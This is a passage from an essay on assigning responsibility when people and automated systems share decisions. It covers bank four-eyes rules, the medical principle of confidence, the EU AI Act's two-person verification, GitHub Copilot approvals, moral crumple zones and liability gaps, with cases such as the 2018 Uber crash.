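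When participants in these experiments can rate each person separately, they do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among them. This suggests that the pie fallacy is not built into the everyday idea of responsibility. It doesn't prove Zimmerman and Kaiserman right, but defenders of fixed shares cannot claim common sense as clear support.

Such judgements are much weaker evidence about who is responsible in a particular case. In the loan studies, participants had no information about what either partner had done, so a careful judge would have declined to answer, which the slider did not allow. A loan officer's actual responsibility also can't depend on whether a researcher provides one scale or two. Popular opinion should carry more weight on a view like Smiley's, which bases blame partly on people's practices, but even then, opinions that change with the form of the question give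 little guidance.

A juror who blames an AI may mean only that it caused the harm, or may have no better way to express anger at the company behind it, so the juror's blame doesn't show that the AI can deserve it. People can also misjudge their own part in an outcome. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part in causing something.

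Someone investigating a missed cancer can guard against some of these errors by asking separately how responsible the radiologist, the manufacturer and the hospital were, without requiring the answers to add up to 100 per cent. It would also help to establish what each could have seen and changed before asking anyone whom they blame. A radiologist who says "I feel responsible" reveals something important about their attitude to the patient, but the investigator still has to find out whether the radiologist had enough time to look at the image.

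## Rules that fix who must check and who must answer

After an error, an investigator can take months to establish who should have checked what. Institutions that depend on checks have to settle this beforehand, even where philosophers still disagree. A complete rule would name the people who must act, define what counts as a check and make somebody answerable for errors, but most rules do only part of this.

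### Two managers at the head of a bank

Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, a supervisor may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. The German Banking Act has a similar requirement and excludes managers who serve only on an honorary basis. Bankers call this a four-eyes principle, but it differs from the rule that one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The two-manager requirement ensures that a second manager can see what the first is doing, but it doesn't require both to examine every decision.

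German supervisors have long had a stricter rule for riskier loans, which need two votes in favour, one from the department that sells loans and one from a department independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or refer it to a higher level. The second voter's department does not depend on making the sale, which removes one of the conditions under which partners in the bribery experiments encouraged each other.

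The managers may divide the departments among themselves, but German supervisors hold all of them responsible for organising the bank properly. The manager who runs the computer systems can't dismiss a failure of lending controls as a colleague's business. Each manager has full role responsibility rather than a share of a fixed amount. Whether a particular manager must also pay for a loss is a separate question.

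### The physician in charge and the principle of confidence

Hospitals usually place final responsibility on one person, the physician in charge, who decides on the diagnosis and, as Kempt and Nagel note, generally bears the liability for it even after a second opinion. The patient then knows whom to ask, and someone is responsible for every decision. But the arrangement does not settle how closely the physician must check everyone else's work, and a surgeon cannot check everything the anaesthetist does and still complete the operation.

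In *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022), Verdicchio and Perin discuss the legal *principle of confidence*. Under this principle, someone who takes part in a shared activity may assume that the others are meeting their own duties of care, and need not constantly check. Drivers and surgical teams rely on each other in this way. The assumption no longer holds when there are clear and concrete signs that someone is failing in their duties, so a surgeon who notices the anaesthetist falling asleep must act.

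The principle of confidence suits people who divide their work, but it does not excuse people whose job is to repeat a colleague's work. A second radiologist may rely on the technician to have labelled the image correctly, but not on the first radiologist to have found the tumour. A hospital therefore has to make clear whether it wants someone to contribute their own part or to check somebody else's. Otherwise, a nurse who countersigns for a medicine might think the principle lets them trust the dose without checking it.

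Verdicchio and Perin propose extending the principle to diagnostic software. A doctor could normally rely on the software's output but would have a duty to contradict it in some cases, such as when the hospital uses the software for a purpose outside its authorisation or when the doctor has concrete and serious doubts about its reliability. The doctor would remain morally accountable for the final decision, though not always legally liable. Because reliance would be the normal case, doctors would not have to justify themselves every time they followed the software and it turned out to be wrong.

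They also acknowledge problems with this proposal. It may be too early to assume that such software is normally reliable. Doctors also have to examine an output for signs of error, so the principle can't save as much work as it seems to. And the original principle concerns people who owe each other care, whereas a machine has no such duty. A doctor's confidence would make better sense as confidence in the people who tested and maintain the machine.

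Many people may have to answer for a single result. Verdicchio and Perin reject a proposal by Bitterman and colleagues to divide liability between the clinician and the AI developer according to how far the task is automated. Their counterexample is software that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Its result depends on the maker of the scanner, the company whose program cleans up the images, and the technicians who maintain an atlas of the average brain. It also depends on the researchers who chose which measurements to take, the programmers and the clinician. A rule that divides liability between only two parties would leave out most of these people.

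### Two people to confirm a match

The European Union's AI Act applies a four-eyes principle to remote biometric identification, in which a machine identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

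This exception covers some of the settings in which a mistake can do the most harm, such as an arrest or a refusal of entry. As a further safeguard, police who identify people from recorded material may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the machine's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They need some other basis as well, but the rule doesn't require a second person to check the decision.

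The two-person rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include biometric identification.

Suppose a stadium's cameras match 20 visitors with banned fans, and 15 of the matches are wrong. A steward who mistakenly confirms 20 per cent of wrong matches would, working alone, turn away three innocent visitors on average. Under the two-person rule, one steward's doubt is enough to let a visitor in. Two such stewards would turn away an average of 0.6 innocent visitors if their mistakes were independent, and 1.3 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3.

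The two stewards' judgements are likely to be somewhat correlated because both start from the same two photographs and the machine's suggestion that they show the same person. Article 14 also does not expressly forbid the second steward from seeing the first one's answer. A recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's rules), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two may belong to one organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator. An organisation that wants independent checks will therefore have to do more than the text requires.

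Article 14 governs how providers design their systems, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to suitable people and support them. Article 14 does not provide for compensation if two stewards wrongly turn a visitor away, and the stewards' own liability depends on other law.

### Who may approve code written by a machine

Programmers who use GitHub, a site where teams store and change code together, propose each change in a *pull request*. Many teams require a colleague's approval before the change goes into use. GitHub also offers an AI agent, Copilot, that can write or review code, so the company has had to decide whose approval counts.

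When someone asks Copilot to write code, GitHub in effect treats that person as an author. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve the change. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review. Otherwise, a programmer could request a change, approve it and put it into use without anyone else looking at it.

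GitHub has loosened the rule for reviews by Copilot. According to an earlier version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, Copilot could only comment, and its reviews never counted as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. Any later change to the code cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

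A team that requires one approval and turns this setting on can put a programmer's work into use without a second person reading it. The rule still requires two parties, but only one of them can answer for the result. The announcement does not settle whether Copilot may also approve code it wrote. If it may, the same blind spots could affect both the writing and the review unless the company separately requires human approval.

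GitHub has also relaxed a different check. When Copilot changes code, automated programs that test or install it may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default a person must approve before these programs run. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can drop that approval to save time. In both cases, the administrator decides how much human checking remains, so if something goes wrong, that decision deserves as much attention as the reviewer's.

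GitLab, a code-hosting site, records who set an AI agent to work. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes how the site combines the agent's account with that of the person who made the request. The agent can do only what that person is allowed to do, and the record still shows that an agent made the change. Unless the agent ran on a schedule, the record identifies someone to ask about the change, but it doesn't show that this person understood the code.

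*Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, a user request to GitLab, proposes two human approvals for code written by AI and one for code written by people. The proposal has a sound basis, because two people have thought about the code when a colleague reviews a programmer's work, but perhaps only one has when a person approves code written by an agent.

### Who may be an author

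The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically revise the paper, and approved the final version. The author must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

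The committee excludes AI tools because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A language model might meet the conditions on contributing and writing, so the exclusion doesn't depend on the quality of its work. The human authors must disclose their use of AI and answer for what it produced.

Co-authors need not repeat each other's work. A statistician doesn't have to re-examine the patients, but should know which co-author is responsible for that part and trust that person's integrity. This resembles the principle of confidence, except that every author has also agreed to help resolve any doubts that arise later.

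| | Who must act | What counts as a check | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two bank managers** | At least two people who direct the bank | No set procedure, but two separate votes for riskier German loans | All the managers, for how they organise the bank |
| **Physician in charge** | The physician who decides on the diagnosis | Due care, with reliance on colleagues unless there are signs of error | Mainly that physician |
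| **AI Act, Article 14(5)** | At least two competent people with authority | Separate verification of the machine's match | Left to other law |
| **GitHub, for code by Copilot** | Someone other than the person who requested it | An approval, with no set procedure | Left to the team and other law |
| **Medical authorship** | Every author | Approval of the final version | Every author |

Unlike the other arrangements, authorship requires people to accept accountability as a condition of taking part. But people can accept it without being able to fulfil it. A senior professor who signs a paper without reading it, for example, has formally agreed to answer for work they may be unable to explain.

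### When a signature is only nominal

Such a signature is nominal when the signer could not have noticed an error or could not have acted on it. The signer may lack time. A manager who has to approve 240 payments in a four-hour shift has an average of one minute for each, including the ones that need a telephone call. The signer may also lack information, or may be formally allowed to refuse but know that refusing would anger the person who decides on promotions.

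Organisations can easily mistake a nominal role for a real one. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, notes that companies asked to document human oversight under the AI Act often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who holds a post, but not whether that person has ever stopped anything. A record of refusals is more informative, but if errors are rare, an approver who has never refused anything may be careless or may have had nothing to refuse.

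The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris involved no AI, but it shows how a human check can fail before anyone can exercise judgement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example. The detection system sent the word "fire", but not the exact location, to an employee on his third day in the job. He had to send a guard to confirm the fire before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and the employee called his manager, who did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

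Blaming the employee would overlook nearly everything that the cathedral could have changed. Chiodo and colleagues sort the possible causes of such failures into five groups: the machine, the organisation of the work, the link between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as laws. In this case, they identify poor training, an incomplete message and too little time to react. They also list a lack of courage, because the employee called his manager instead of the fire brigade. But a new employee who needs courage to call the fire brigade may have too little authority.

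### A formal comparison of human roles

Chiodo and colleagues also compare what the human can do in different *human-in-the-loop* systems. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause to ask an outside source, the oracle, a question and then continue with the answer. Here, the human is the oracle. A question is *real* only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The human's power to stop the machine doesn't count.

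| Set-up | Formal definition | With a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivial monitoring** | No real questions, so the human can only let the machine finish or stop it | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| **Endpoint action** | One real question, whose answer is the output | The driver chooses between the fastest route, the most economical one and others |
| **Involved interaction** | More than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver mentions wanting to visit a sibling, and the planner asks about times and luggage before perhaps suggesting the train |

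These three setups correspond to well-known mathematical distinctions. In trivial monitoring, the machine computes a *total function*: its program fixes an output for every input. Endpoint action is a *many-one reduction*, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle (the human), whose answer solves it. Involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, in which the machine can query the oracle repeatedly and use each answer to decide what to do next. With the same oracle, a Turing reduction can solve more problems, so Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction makes the most of what the human knows.

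They point out that the mathematics leaves out human limits. Formally, answering a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is much the same as making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but a person could never read the whole list, while 20 questions are manageable.

The classification helps show when a human role is only nominal. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score could amount to a solely automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. In Chiodo and colleagues' interpretation, the lender's employee appeared to perform endpoint action but really did trivial monitoring, because the employee considered only the score. They want the law to require endpoint action as a minimum in high-stakes decisions, with involved interaction as the ideal.

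This is less convincing as advice on checking. The manager who can only release or refuse a payment is a trivial monitor by their definition, yet refusing the payment is what stops a fraud. In a footnote, they accept that a person with only this power may have a crucial role in safety. The value of a veto depends on whether the person has enough time, information and authority to use it, and the formal definition includes none of these.

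Close interaction can even undermine a second check. A radiologist who answers the software's questions during its analysis has helped produce the result, and can't then treat it as independent confirmation. A hospital may prefer this if it wants the best single diagnosis, but if it wants two chances to notice a tumour, it should keep the readings separate until both are complete.

Chiodo and colleagues see another drawback. The more often a person and a machine respond to each other, the harder it is to establish afterwards who contributed what. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability, partly because they treat explaining what happened as the same as predicting what will happen. But a record of the moves in a chess game explains a good deal about how one player lost, even though nobody could have predicted the game from its opening. They are right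 that we can't always tell from logs how much one answer mattered, but a person can be answerable for a careless answer even if nobody can measure its effect on the result.

### Liability that falls on the wrong person

Rules that always place a human beside the machine can prevent a responsibility gap by creating a different injustice, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame despite having little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light seemed to indicate that a valve had closed but showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on the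 operators.

A fatal accident in March 2018 is a harder case. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it approached a woman crossing the road. Its operator was supposed to watch constantly with her hands near the wheel. Chiodo and colleagues give the sequence, counted back from the collision:

- **5.6 seconds:** The system detected the pedestrian, but kept classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else because nobody had programmed it to expect people crossing outside a marked crossing.
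- **1.5 seconds:** It first predicted a collision.
- **0.2 seconds:** It warned the operator.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator took the wheel.

Nobody could have responded effectively to that warning. But the operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and someone watching the road might have braked in time, so she was not a blameless scapegoat. Only she faced criminal liability, not Uber, although investigators had criticised the company's safety culture. The injustice was to treat her fault as though it left none for anyone else, which is the pie fallacy. Her inattention doesn't excuse a company that expected one person to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

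In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) count such cases as *liability gaps*, which they define as situations where legal liability does not match moral responsibility. They distinguish four types. In the first, the law holds nobody liable. In the second, it holds the wrong party liable, as in a moral crumple zone. In the third, several parties are liable but blame each other until all escape liability. In the fourth, several legal systems apply, and each party may rely on whichever suits it best.

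When nobody is liable for a harm, there is not always a liability gap. Custers and colleagues contrast a lightning strike, which leaves no such gap, with a self-learning drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes onto a bystander. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can reply that the drone did what it was supposed to do. But somebody chose to fly the drone and perhaps profited from the flight. Custers and colleagues therefore consider three grounds for liability: being at fault, being able to prevent the harm, and benefiting from the activity.

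They propose replacing the gaps with overlaps. The law could presume that everyone involved in developing and using a technology is liable, unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. It could also recognise partial duties, each with a partial liability. For example, a radiologist who can't repair the software might still have to report that it keeps missing one kind of tumour.

The presumption would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside a company. But applying it to individual employees could worsen the moral crumple zone problem, because the operator of a machine is the easiest person to identify and may be the least able to afford a defence. It would be fairer to apply it to the companies that make or use the technology, and to require proof of fault before an employee has to pay. Custers and colleagues concede that their approach might discourage innovation and that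 courts would need to work out the details.

### What different remedies can repair

Assigning a named role helps most when everyone would otherwise assume that somebody else will act. The assistant bosun of the Herald of Free Enterprise had a named role, but the ferry still sailed with its doors open. The person in the role also needs the power to stop the work and a replacement when absent. Chiodo and colleagues add that an organisation should expect no more of people than they are competent to do. A hospital that makes one radiologist responsible for monitoring its software should therefore free some of that radiologist's time and provide the software's error records.

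Checkers can guard against priming and automation bias by recording their own judgement before they see the colleague's or the machine's result. This is easy when both parties do the whole task, but a code reviewer can't judge a change without seeing it. The reviewer could instead write down what the change should do, and which tests it should pass, before reading the code. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Hiding the machine's answer until they have given their own would probably protect them better than a warning.

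Recording a reason for each approval makes it harder to hide that someone approved a case without properly checking it. A useful record states what the approver examined and what doubts remained. It also protects careful approvers, who can show, for example, that they missed a faint tumour despite a proper search. But people under pressure will copy the same sentence into every form, and a language model can write a different, plausible one each time. Managers would therefore have to compare a sample of the reasons with the actual cases.

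Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the running example, the woman learns of her missed cancer after a year. If the hospital had kept its logs for only six months, it could no longer use them to find out when the radiologist saw the machine's result.

Developer liability covers decisions that no checker controls, such as the 0.2-second warning in the Uber car. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix defects, but it does not help much if the software was sound and the hospital gave its radiologists ten seconds for each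 image.

When nobody can establish which party caused the harm, courts may have to divide the cost another way. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several careless employers, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had added, so one responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure owed 30 per cent of the damages. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, and a victim can now claim the full amount from any responsible employer, which can then recover contributions from the others.

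The choice between these rules matters most when one party has gone bankrupt. Under proportional liability, the victim loses that party's share, while under the later rule the remaining parties have to cover it. If a hospital and a software company were both at fault for a missed cancer, the later rule would also let the woman receive money without first working out how much each had contributed.
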